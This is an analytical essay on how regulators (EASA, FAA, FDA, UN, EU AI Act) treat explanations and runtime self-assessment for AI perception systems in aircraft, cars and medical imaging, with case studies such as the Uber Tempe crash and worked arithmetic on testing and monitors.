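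Refusals can be far more common than in the trial. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, studied 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital in 2020 and 2021. The system refused images from 26.1% of patients, and staff couldn't get a full set of photographs from another 10.5%, so only 63.4% received a result. The study allowed neither eye drops nor new photographs after a refusal, which explains much of the difference. Eye doctors who looked at the same photographs mostly agreed about which were unreadable.

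Patients whose images the system rejected were 61 years old on average, compared with 46 for those who got a diagnosis. Cataracts and small pupils also made rejection more likely. Of 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, 37% had no full set of photographs, so the system was less likely to diagnose some of the patients who most needed it.

Better cameras may lower the refusal rate. AEYE Health's press release *New Real-World Data Shows AEYE-DS Autonomous AI Achieving a 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a study at an Israeli clinic in which the competing system gave results for 245 of 256 patients without eye drops. The operator was a novice with one hour of training, but the camera was a newer model than the one in the American trial. A clinic can't infer its own refusal rate from either figure unless its camera, staff and patients are similar.

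## What regulators and standards ask for

Authorities differ in what information they want about a perception system and how far they can require it. Laws are binding. Guidance describes what an authority expects, and a developer can usually propose another way of meeting the underlying rule. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. Aviation has the most detailed texts on explanation and self-assessment, but as of October 2026 nearly all of them are guidance or proposals.

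### EASA's two kinds of explainability

EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02, published in March 2024, covers machine learning systems that assist people or act under their oversight. EASA calls it a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, and intends it to help companies prepare for approval until formal rules exist.

EASA already applies its first two concept papers in certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs with features that the existing rules don't cover. One special condition for small aeroplanes, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, lists the first issue of the Concept Paper as advisory material.

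EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how a machine learning application produces its results. Several objectives under the same heading concern confidence scores and runtime monitors, which are forms of self-assessment, and a developer could meet those objectives without explaining any outputs.

The first kind, development and post-operations explainability, is for developers, certifying authorities and accident investigators. The applicant, meaning the company seeking approval, has to identify these groups and work out what each needs to know. At a minimum, the explanations should clarify the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias and help show that the system has no unintended behaviour. The applicant then documents its methods. EASA mentions heat maps as an example and expects research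 to produce better techniques.

The objective on methods doesn't require a test of faithfulness. Read literally, it would allow an applicant to submit maps from Guided Backpropagation, even though these maps stayed the same in one experiment when researchers randomised the network. An alert authority would object, but it would have to supply its own grounds for the objection.

EASA also treats explanation as secondary to learning assurance. It uses that term for evidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model works well enough on new data. EASA considers explainability impractical without this evidence, which fits Oh and Jin's argument about track records.

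### Monitoring and recording

Four of EASA's objectives describe what the system should be able to report about itself during operation, but they leave much for the applicant and the authority to settle.

| Objective | What the system should be able to do | What the objective leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | Indicate the level of confidence in an output, based on measurements or an estimate of uncertainty | How well calibrated the indication has to be |
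| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs are within the operational design domain, in both range and distribution | How many false alarms are acceptable |
| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs are within the specified performance limits | How to do this without knowing the true answer |
| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence is at the specified level | Where to set the level |

EXP-05 combines two of the questions that Dario and colleagues treat separately, one about the operational design domain and one about similarity to the training data. EXP-06 is the hardest to meet, because the wrong one of two parallel runways would pass even the geometric check on runway corners.

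EASA reasonably leaves out numbers, because the same text covers landing aids, air traffic control and maintenance. But without them, two companies could meet the same objective with monitors of very different quality.

The system's developer also has to provide a way to record operational data. EASA distinguishes three uses for this data: the airline checks that its crews use the system safely, the developer looks for unexpected behaviour across many flights, and investigators reconstruct accidents. For investigators, the record should contain the inputs and outputs in the order they occurred, and on an aircraft it should be stored in memory that survives a crash.

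Recording the inputs is important because an investigator with only the outputs would know where the network put the runway but couldn't run a masking method such as D-RISE to test why.

According to EASA, developers who reuse an approved model on a new computing platform have to revisit the objectives on confidence, monitoring and recording, but not the choice of explanation methods. If they install the model on another aircraft, they have to revisit both.

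### What a pilot should receive

EASA's second kind, operational explainability, is for the people who use the system, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers. Whether they need an explanation depends on how much the system does. At Level 1A, the system only adds to what a person can perceive. EASA's example is a cockpit display that points out other aircraft, and EASA considers the existing rules on cockpit design sufficient for it. Specific explanations become necessary at Level 1B, where the system supports a decision, for example by proposing a diversion airport.

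This guidance may therefore not require a perception system to explain its outputs if it only shows a pilot what is there. This is a little surprising, since a pilot can act on a wrongly placed aircraft symbol as easily as on bad advice. But pilots already have procedures for checking instruments against one another and against the view outside.

When users need explanations, these should be clear and help them judge whether a decision or action is appropriate. They might include the system's goal, the circumstances it took into account, the weight it gave each factor or the source of its data. The amount of detail should suit the task and the user's experience. EASA also suggests that users who trust the system may accept less detail, which is risky advice if their trust is misplaced.

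EASA sees no benefit in real-time explanations in time-critical situations, and accepts that they can come afterwards or on request. Knowledge from training also counts as "latent explainability", because pilots can use it to interpret what the system does. A pilot one kilometre from the runway would have to rely mainly on that knowledge and on warnings. Training should therefore cover what to do when a monitor reports a problem, and pilots should receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to act on it.

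One objective, EXP-17, comes close to requiring faithful explanations. Under it, the applicant should "ensure the validity of the specified explanation" for each output relevant to the user's task. EASA proposes means of compliance for most of the surrounding objectives but none for this one. The randomisation and deletion tests for heat maps would be obvious candidates, although passing them doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful.

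For Level 2 systems, which can carry out actions themselves under human oversight, EASA also asks that the system be able to diagnose a failure and tell the user what went wrong, why, and how it affects the results. This is very ambitious for a perception system, because it can't report an error that its own checks miss.

### Limits on use, and a fallback

Aviation engineers give each piece of hardware or software a development assurance level. Level A is for items whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, and lower levels are for less serious effects. EASA will initially not accept applications with machine learning items at levels A or B if the systems are trained on labelled examples, as the runway networks are. For systems that learn from unlabelled data, it will accept only level D, which is for minor effects.

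These limits exist because operating experience is lacking and, for some of the most demanding objectives, there is no agreed way to meet them. A landing network whose errors could by themselves cause a crash would normally fall outside the limits, however well it explained its outputs. EASA intends to revisit the limits as experience grows.

EASA also accepts that developers may not be able to provide complete evidence on explainability and learning assurance, because a model's inner workings can remain too opaque. In that case, the applicant has to decide whether the remaining risk calls for an additional layer of protection, such as a monitor that rejects bad outputs and switches to a conventional backup system, or a way for the user to turn the function off. Systems with more authority and more critical functions are more likely to need such protection.

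This fallback can't make up for gaps in the safety assessment, but within the limits on criticality it gives a developer a way to get approval for a network that nobody can fully explain. The developer must then show that the monitor catches the errors that matter. Replacing an explanation with a monitor doesn't necessarily make the case easier, since the runway monitors did poorly in the tests by Dario and colleagues.

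### Towards aviation rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first formal proposal for rules on AI. EASA presents it as a response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes it as the first step in a longer rulemaking task.

The proposal turns the approach of the Concept Paper into general specifications for all aviation sectors. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that it would classify systems by their level of authority and then adjust the requirements to each system's effect on safety. The proposal keeps explainability, risk mitigation and human oversight, so the main change appears to be in legal form. A second proposal would link the general specifications to existing aviation regulations.

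That link doesn't exist yet. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported during EASA's conference in September 2026 that public comments had closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses. Developers applying for approval now therefore still work with the Concept Paper and special conditions.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper for comment until 12 August. It adds Level 3, where a system works with a remote human or with none, and covers more techniques, including reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards and penalties. EASA had already concluded in Issue 02 that a fully autonomous system needs no explanations for an end user, because it has no end user, though developers, authorities and investigators would still need them. The user's need for explanation thus grows as the system takes over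 more of the work, until the system is fully autonomous and has no user.

In a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warned that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggested that authorities ask whether people can realistically perform their expected role in abnormal situations, which evidence authorities can review themselves, and which may need independent assessment. The first systems to win approval may have modest roles. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names alerts about possible runway overruns, followed by traffic detection.

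The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has taken a less detailed approach. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out non-binding principles and plans, and has no counterpart to EASA's numbered objectives on explainability. It distinguishes systems that stop learning before operation from those that keep learning, and recommends starting with lower-risk uses. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because the people who design and use it remain responsible.

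American developers still have to meet the binding airworthiness rules, including those on dangerous failures, and agree with the FAA on how to show that a novel design meets them. This lets the FAA avoid committing to explanation methods that may turn out to be unreliable, but makes it harder for developers to know in advance which evidence will be enough.

### Cars that fail without a fault

A car's perception system can miss a cyclist even if every component works as designed. ISO 21448 (2022), an international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers such hazards, as well as foreseeable misuse. Developers have to look for triggering conditions, such as low sun behind a cyclist, test how the system handles them and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have to look for hazardous situations they haven't thought of, and keep monitoring the system after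 release.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles more specifically. It asks for safety requirements for the AI component, suitable training and test data, and an assurance argument that the component meets its requirements. A PAS, or publicly available specification, can be published faster than a full ISO standard. Both texts are voluntary.

Neither requires the car to explain individual outputs to its driver. The information is mainly for the engineers and safety assessors who decide whether the car is ready for the road. An explanation can help them find a triggering condition. For example, if heat maps suggest that a detector relies on the stripes of a crossing to recognise pedestrians, engineers should test it on pedestrians elsewhere.

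UN regulations bind manufacturers that seek approval in the countries that apply them. The United States does not use this approval system, so manufacturers there certify their own vehicles. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads. The system has to recognise when it is reaching the limits of its operating conditions and ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the system generally waits at least ten seconds before starting a manoeuvre to stop the car safely.

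A takeover request is a very simple self-assessment. The driver learns that the system can't continue, but doesn't get a confidence score or see which object caused the difficulty. The approval authority gets much more, including documents on how the manufacturer has made the system safe.

The regulation also requires a recorder that logs events such as switching the system on or off, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres and collisions. Investigators can use this record to establish whether the person or the system was driving. The record doesn't have to include what the perception system detected, so it supports far less analysis than the one EASA wants.

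UN negotiators have drafted a broader regulation on automated driving systems and scheduled its adoption for June 2026. It would require a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and reports on how the vehicles perform in use. A UN regulation takes effect at least six months after the UN notifies the participating countries, so this one could not be in force in October 2026 even if it were adopted on schedule.

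### Medical images and independent review

In 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of non-binding guiding principles. They describe transparency as clearly communicating a device's intended use, development and performance and, when available, its logic. Because developers need to communicate the logic only when it is available, they can follow the principles without being able to explain how a network reached a diagnosis.

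The information is for everyone the device affects, including doctors, patients, hospital administrators and the people who maintain it. In draft guidance from January 2025 on AI-enabled device software, the FDA recommends telling users what data the device needs, what its output means, how well it performs in relevant groups of patients and what its known limitations are. The guidance includes an example model card, a short summary of such facts. Most of this describes the device as a whole, so it would be the same for every patient.

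Under a US law, the 21st Century Cures Act (2016), some software that advises doctors doesn't count as a medical device if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations and needn't rely mainly on them. For example, a program might recommend a drug and show the guideline and laboratory results behind its advice. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so a network that reads chest X-rays for diagnosis remains a device even if every output comes with a faithful heat map.

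This seems sensible, because a doctor can check whether a guideline supports the recommendation but can't check a heat map in the same way. For systems whose outputs doctors can't check this way, the FDA relies on other evidence, such as the clinical trial of IDx-DR.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding law and entered into force in August 2024, but most of its requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Three articles are especially relevant to perception systems.

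Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the deployer (the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its limitations and circumstances that could create risks. They must also describe its technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable".

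Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, ignore or override that output, and stop the system if necessary. They should also be aware that people tend to rely too much on automatic outputs. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the developer must state the accuracy in the instructions.

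None of the three articles prescribes heat maps, confidence scores or a maximum calibration error. A developer could argue that good instructions and training let a doctor interpret a plain label correctly, but an authority could reply that the doctor also needs to know how certain the label is. Technical standards should eventually settle more of this. The voluntary technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) sets out explainability goals for different groups, including users, auditors and authorities.

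Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. For example, if police arrest a man after a camera system matches his face to a suspect's, he could ask what part the match played, subject to exceptions in other laws. He would not necessarily learn which features of his face the network relied on.

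The right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometrics, employment and law enforcement, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are safety components of a product. A pedestrian hit by an automated car therefore can't use Article 86 to demand an explanation from the carmaker. Data protection law may help in some other cases. *Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EU and British versions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them.

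### How the Act reaches aircraft and cars

Articles 13 to 15 don't apply directly to perception systems in aircraft and cars. Instead, the Act amends the laws for those sectors, through Article 108 for aviation and Articles 107 and 109 for road vehicles. When the European Commission writes certain new rules under these laws for AI safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, but it has room to adapt them. EASA's 2025 proposal is the first large attempt to adapt them to aviation. Slides by EASA representative David Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, already relate EASA's ethics objectives to individual articles of the Act.

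The Commission does not have to take Article 86 into account. For aircraft and cars, the Act therefore points towards informing users, overseers and authorities, but gives injured people no right to an explanation.

The EU has also postponed the high-risk requirements, most of which were due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), partly because technical standards were missing and national authorities were being appointed slowly. Parliament approved an amended version in June 2026, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The changes took effect on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*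 (July 2026).

*EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (McGinley, 2026) lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The first date applies to the face-matching camera, and the second to most diagnostic imaging software. For a landing aid or a car's pedestrian detector, the date that matters is when new aviation or vehicle rules take effect.

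### What the records showed after the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. A human operator was in the driver's seat, but the automated system was driving. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. It can find causes and recommend changes, but it can't impose rules.

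The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's recorded perception outputs. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h, so 5.6 seconds before the impact it was about 110 metres away.

| Seconds before impact | Label given to Herzberg | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
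| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The record showed that the sensors had detected her in the dark, which ruled out the simplest explanation. It also showed that the system never labelled her a pedestrian and kept changing its prediction of her path, although she was walking steadily across the road.

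To understand why, the investigators needed to know how Uber had designed the software. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path. A woman who had been crossing the road for several seconds could therefore look to the software like a new, stationary object. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

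When the system recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed its response by one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard. It had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while its own system was driving. At this speed, the car needed roughly 30 metres to stop under hard braking, but only about 24 metres remained when the system recognised the danger. At 2.6 seconds before the impact, about 50 metres had remained.

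The labels showed that the network classified Herzberg as a vehicle, then as something else, then as a bicycle, but not what in the laser data led to each classification. A faithful explanation might have shown that the bicycle or the shopping bags on it caused the errors. But the investigators could identify the more important design faults without one. A system that kept an object's earlier positions after its label changed could have predicted her path much better, even if the label was still wrong.

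In hindsight, a runtime monitor could also have treated the repeated changes of label as a sign that the system couldn't reliably identify the object, and slowed the car. Nobody knows how often such a monitor would have raised false alarms on ordinary drives.

The NTSB used video from inside the car to explain why the operator failed to intervene, which the perception outputs could not do either. The video showed that she had been looking down at her phone for much of the trip, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its weak supervision of operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and insufficient oversight by the state of Arizona. The NTSB recommended that the federal government require companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to submit safety self-assessments,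 which were voluntary at the time.

The investigators had so much evidence because the test car logged its perception outputs in detail. If it had carried only the recorder that UN Regulation No. 157 requires, they could have learned that the automated system was driving and when the collision happened. The regulation wouldn't have required the car to keep the changing labels that led the NTSB to the software faults.

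## The argument that justification supports certification

Authorities ask for explanations and self-assessments partly because they expect them to help in deciding whether to approve a system. The argument behind this has five premises:

1. Testing alone cannot show that a perception system fails as rarely as a critical use requires.
2. Explanations reveal faults that tests miss.
3. Self-assessment catches failures in operation.
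4. An authority can verify both.
5. Together they lower the remaining risk enough to matter.

If all five are true, an authority could approve some systems that it would otherwise have to refuse. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, reviewed 217 papers published between 2015 and 2020. They found that no certification method for systems with machine learning existed at the time, and that researchers mostly studied explanation, uncertainty and verification separately. Little research therefore supported the claim that the three work well together.

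### How much testing it would take

Suppose an authority wants to be 95% confident that a landing aid fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 landings. If the true failure rate is $\alpha$, the chance of $n$ independent landings without a failure is $(1-\alpha)^n$. The test has to be long enough that a system with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would have at most a 5% chance of passing it:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)} \approx \frac{3}{\alpha} = 300{,}000.$$

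A single failure during the test raises the number of landings needed to about 474,000. For a failure rate of one in a billion, the test would take three billion landings without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent. A camera that takes 30 images a second records 300,000 images in under three hours, but they might cover only a few dozen approaches in one kind of weather. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) applies the same formula to driving data. Even a failure-rate limit of 1 in 100 requires 299 independent recordings, and the validation part of nuScenes has only 150 scenes. A simulator could produce 300,000 landings much faster, but these would show only how often the system fails in the simulator.

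The same arithmetic applies to conventional avionics software, but its reviewers can fill some of the gap by tracing each behaviour back to a specification. They can't do this for a trained network, so explanations are meant to replace part of the evidence that tracing would have provided.

The first premise is therefore true of landing aids and other systems that must almost never fail, but not of every perception system. For example, a trial with 900 patients was large enough to test whether IDx-DR met the FDA's accuracy targets.

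### Faults that more tests would not find

A network that recognises pneumonia by the mark one hospital's X-ray machine leaves on its images could pass 300,000 tests on images from that hospital. The calculation above applies only to inputs like those in the test, so somebody has to judge whether the test images represent the conditions of use.

Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, doubt that anyone can guarantee this for images of an open environment. Their white paper comes from DEEL, a French and Canadian research programme, and its contributors include engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and the French railway SNCF. They consider the problem more manageable for mammograms, which all show the same part of the body under controlled conditions. For street scenes, they think developers can detect some cases of unrepresentative data but can't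 rule out all of them.

Heat maps have helped to detect such cases, including the horse classifier and the COVID-19 networks, so the second premise is true in this sense. But an authority wants to know that no serious fault remains. A search that finds none is good evidence of this only if it would probably have found one had it existed.

Suppose that one network in five relies on a dangerous shortcut, and that analysts with heat maps find 60% of these shortcuts and never report one that isn't there. If they find nothing in a particular network, the chance that it has a shortcut falls from 20% to

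$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.4}{0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8} \approx 9\%.$$

This is a worthwhile improvement, but still far from 1 in 100,000. The 60% figure is also invented. A developer could measure the real one by training networks with deliberate shortcuts and checking how many the analysts find, although planted shortcuts may be easier to spot than natural ones.

Retraining a network to fix a fault can change every parameter, so the developer can't assume that earlier test results still apply. Delseny and colleagues say that after an accident, an explanation should help investigators find both the cause of the failure and its scope, meaning the other situations in which the system would fail for the same reason. They consider the scope hard to establish because it depends on what the training algorithm did internally.

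### Whether an authority can check an explanation

Delseny and colleagues argue that a precise and correct explanation of a model would give an authority confidence, because the authority could then properly understand the design it was assessing. But in 2021 they noted that nobody could guarantee such explanations were possible, and that there were no concrete methods for showing that an explanation was correct. They left open how far certification needs explainability and when an explanation is acceptable.

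Since then, researchers have learned more about how explanations fail than about how to prove that one is correct. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a theorem that limits what people can conclude from some popular heat maps. Foutter and colleagues developed consistency checks that can be used to reject explanations but not to certify them. In 2024, EASA still proposed no means of compliance for its objective on valid explanations.

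Work on narrower claims has progressed further. An authority can test directly how a network reacts to a watermark, or confirm from the design of the DeepMind and Moorfields retinal system that its diagnosis depends only on the tissue map. Neither check requires trusting a heat map, but both leave most of the network's behaviour unexplained.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, raise the further problem that explanations are sometimes given in adversarial contexts, where the interests of the provider and the recipient conflict. In a cooperative context, such as debugging, both want the same thing. But a bank that has refused a loan, for example, has no incentive to give the applicant an explanation that would help them challenge the refusal.

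Explanations made after the fact are ambiguous, so a provider can choose a convenient one without lying. Bordt and colleagues identify four choices that affect the result: the explanation method, its settings, the exact shape of the model's decision boundary, and the reference data that some methods compare a case with. In one of their examples, two methods gave different explanations for the same decision by the same model. One showed a strong contribution from the first of 12 features, while the other gave most weight to the ninth. On a standard credit dataset, they found more than 100 different changes per person that would each have reversed the decision.

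Explanations also depend on the choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their explanations differed even for a case where they made the same prediction. On breast cancer data, the explanations for a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those for the same classifier trained on random labels.

Certification is partly adversarial, because the developer wants approval and the authority has to look for reasons to refuse it. But there are several replies to applying the argument here:

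- An authority has more power than a loan applicant. It can demand the network, choose the explanation method and settings itself, and examine thousands of cases.
- Aircraft makers deal with the same authority for decades. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that a provider has more reason to be truthful in a long relationship, where a false explanation would cost it trust.
- The developer also loses if its system causes a crash, so the interests conflict less than in the loan example.
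- Ambiguity does little harm if an explanation only suggests an experiment. If one of five methods marks a watermark, the authority can test the watermark.

The first and last replies are the strongest. Even so, a developer could train twenty equally accurate networks and submit the one with the most reassuring heat maps. An authority could ask for records of all twenty, but only if it knew they existed. The experiments used tables of personal data, so they don't show how much choice of explanations a developer would have with images.

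Bordt and colleagues conclude that examiners would usually do better to test a system's decisions directly. In their view, an authority that wants to leave the developer no discretion would have to forbid opaque models and require interpretable or otherwise constrained ones.

Self-assessments are much easier to verify than explanations because an authority can compare them with facts. For example, it can measure a detector's calibration on labelled images that the developer has never had access to. The fourth premise is therefore much more plausible for self-assessment, if the authority has enough images from each relevant condition.

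### The arithmetic of a monitor

Suppose a perception component fails once in 1,000 uses, and a runtime monitor catches 99% of the failures. Then one failure in 100,000 uses goes undetected. This seems to solve the testing problem, since it takes only about 3,000 failure-free trials to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

The calculation assumes that the monitor works equally well for every failure. But whatever makes the component fail may also blind the monitor. If $p$ is the component's failure rate, $b$ the share of failures that blind the monitor and $c$ the share of the others that it catches, the rate of uncaught failures is

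$$r = p\,\big[\,b + (1-b)(1-c)\,\big].$$

With $p$ at 1 in 1,000 and $c$ at 99%, this gives:

| Share of failures that blind the monitor | Uncaught failures per 100,000 uses |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1% | 2 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 50% | 51 |

If a tenth of the failures blind the monitor, the rate of undetected failures is about eleven times higher than the simple calculation gives. Improving the monitor in other respects hardly helps, because even if the monitor caught every failure that didn't blind it, the rate would still be 10 in 100,000.

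In perception, a component and its monitor often fail from the same cause. In the runway tests by Dario and colleagues, strong noise made both the detector and its model-scope monitor fail. Their three monitors together reached a catch rate of roughly 50%, far below 99%.

An authority therefore needs separate evidence about the monitor, which again requires many trials. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of failures, testers need 299 independent failures, and the monitor must catch all of them. If the component fails once in 1,000 uses, collecting that many failures will take about 299,000 uses. Testers could have used those trials to test the whole system directly.

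Testers can collect failures much faster by causing them, for instance by adding fog to images or covering part of the lens. But the monitor may catch 99% of these failures and a much smaller share of those that occur naturally. Nearly all the reduction in testing comes from assuming that the two shares are the same, or that the component and the monitor fail independently. Engineers have to support that assumption with arguments about the design, for example that the monitor uses a different sensor and method from the component.

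Catching a failure also helps only if a safe response follows. Delseny and colleagues point out that a person who takes over control has very little time to grasp the situation, the reason for the handover and the available actions, and that explaining the model's internal logic at that moment may even be counterproductive. If the monitor catches 99% of failures but one handover in ten goes wrong, about 11 failures per 100,000 uses again lead to trouble.

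### A safety case for a pedestrian brake

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the perception component of SMIRK, an experimental system that brakes for pedestrians in a simulator. Borg and colleagues stress that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

They followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Its six stages cover the scope of the safety case, the safety requirements, the data, and the model's training, verification and integration into the full system. Each stage ends with a written argument, and the method prescribes 34 items of evidence and argument in total, including datasets, test results and logs.

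SMIRK uses a radar and a camera. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an anomaly detector compares the image with the training data, and a set of rules checks whether the result is physically plausible (for example, pedestrians don't fly). The car brakes only if the system is still confident enough after these checks.

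The team kept the operational design domain very small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The requirements include an accuracy of 93% within 80 metres and a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres. They also limit repeated misses. In 99% of five-image sequences, the network may miss the pedestrian in at most one image.

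Testing can show figures like these. Showing a miss rate below 7% takes only 42 independent trials if there are no misses, and more if there are some. The team generated 4,928 scenarios with eight simulated people, who differed in speed, direction and distance. The final verification used people who were not in the training data, including the one child among the eight.

None of SMIRK's networks explains its outputs. Its safety case rests on requirements, data, tests and reviews, so a developer can build a safety case without the kind of explanation that the second premise describes. However, a network trained in a simulator could learn to recognise a quirk in how the simulator draws people. Tests with other people drawn by the same simulator wouldn't reveal this, but a heat map or an edited image might.

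SMIRK's self-assessment also covers only one of the system's two main hazards. The anomaly detector runs after the network has reported a pedestrian, so it can prevent braking for a traffic cone but can't recover a pedestrian the network missed. It may even cause a miss if it rejects a real pedestrian who looks unlike the training data.

Borg and colleagues chose this design because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses, but has no chance to counteract sudden braking for a false alarm. This makes sense for a driver aid. In a car without an attentive driver, misses would matter much more, and the anomaly detector would not reduce them.

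One of their review methods might also help with explanations. Reviewers inspected the requirements separately, and the team used the overlap between their findings to estimate how much work remained. Analysts could use the same method to estimate how many shortcuts in a network are still undiscovered. If one group finds ten shortcuts, another finds eight, and four are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. Together they have found 14, so about six remain. The estimate is too low if some shortcuts are hard for everyone to find, but it would be more informative to an authority than a list of the shortcuts the developer has fixed.

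### Rejecting uncertain detections at a distance and in rain

Patel and Jung examined whether self-assessment can support an analysis under the car safety standard ISO 21448. They trained groups of four networks to find cars in laser scans and draw a box around each one. A detection counted as uncertain if the four networks' boxes differed in position and size, or if their confidence scores for the car were low. The software rejected detections whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold.

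The aim was to keep the share of accepted detections that were wrong, averaged over frames, below a limit such as 1%. A statistical method can choose a threshold that achieves this with a stated probability, but only for data like those used to choose it. Patel and Jung therefore took thresholds chosen for nearby cars or clear weather and tested them on distant cars or in rain.

At a looser limit of 10%, the same threshold gave about 9% wrong detections in clear weather and 17% in rain. The AUROC was 0.844 in clear weather and 0.856 in rain, so it would not have revealed the problem. The uncertainty score still ranked detections well in rain, but more detections were wrong, and the errors were distributed differently over the frames. The rainy scenes also came from different places with different traffic, so rain may not have been the cause.

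Some thresholds stayed within the 1% limit under new conditions, but they accepted at most 29% of the correct detections, so the planning software would never have received the rest. A threshold that rejects almost every detection meets the limit easily, because a frame with no accepted detections counts as having no errors. Patel and Jung therefore want a second target for the share of real cars whose detections reach the planning software.

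All these results assume that frames are independent, but frames from the same recording are similar. When the researchers counted whole recordings instead, they reached a definite result in only 5 of 240 comparisons, all at the 10% limit. For each condition, a 1% limit would have required 299 recordings to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it. An authority can verify a self-assessment in principle, but two of the best-known driving datasets are too small for this at a limit of 1%, let alone 1 in 100,000.

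### What explanation and self-assessment add together

The fifth premise is the hardest to support, though the effect of self-assessment can at least be quantified. In the example where a tenth of failures blind the monitor, the monitor cuts uncaught failures from 100 to 11 in 100,000 uses. That rate could be low enough to justify approving a braking aid whose driver is still watching the road, but it would be far too high for a landing system whose errors could cause a crash.

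Nobody knows how much an explanation, such as a clean set of heat maps, lowers a network's failure rate, so an authority can't subtract that amount from the remaining risk. If it accepts the maps as a reason to require fewer tests, it may end up with weaker evidence than before.

Explanations can still help engineers evaluate a monitor, because they can suggest causes that would make it fail together with the component it checks. The more often the two fail together, the less useful the monitor is. For example, if heat maps indicate that a runway detector and its monitor both depend on white threshold markings, engineers should test them together on worn or snow-covered markings. If both fail, the developer can change the monitor before anyone relies on it.

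This supports only the weaker argument that explanations and self-assessments can make a system safer and help an authority decide what to test. For the most critical uses, they don't yet provide enough evidence to replace the tests that nobody can carry out.

### Approving a system on its results

One alternative is to count a system's errors and ignore how it works. Bordt and colleagues recommend something close to this for decisions about people, and the approval of IDx-DR rested mainly on such evidence. This method is fair to both opaque and interpretable systems, and a developer can't improve the result by choosing a flattering explanation.

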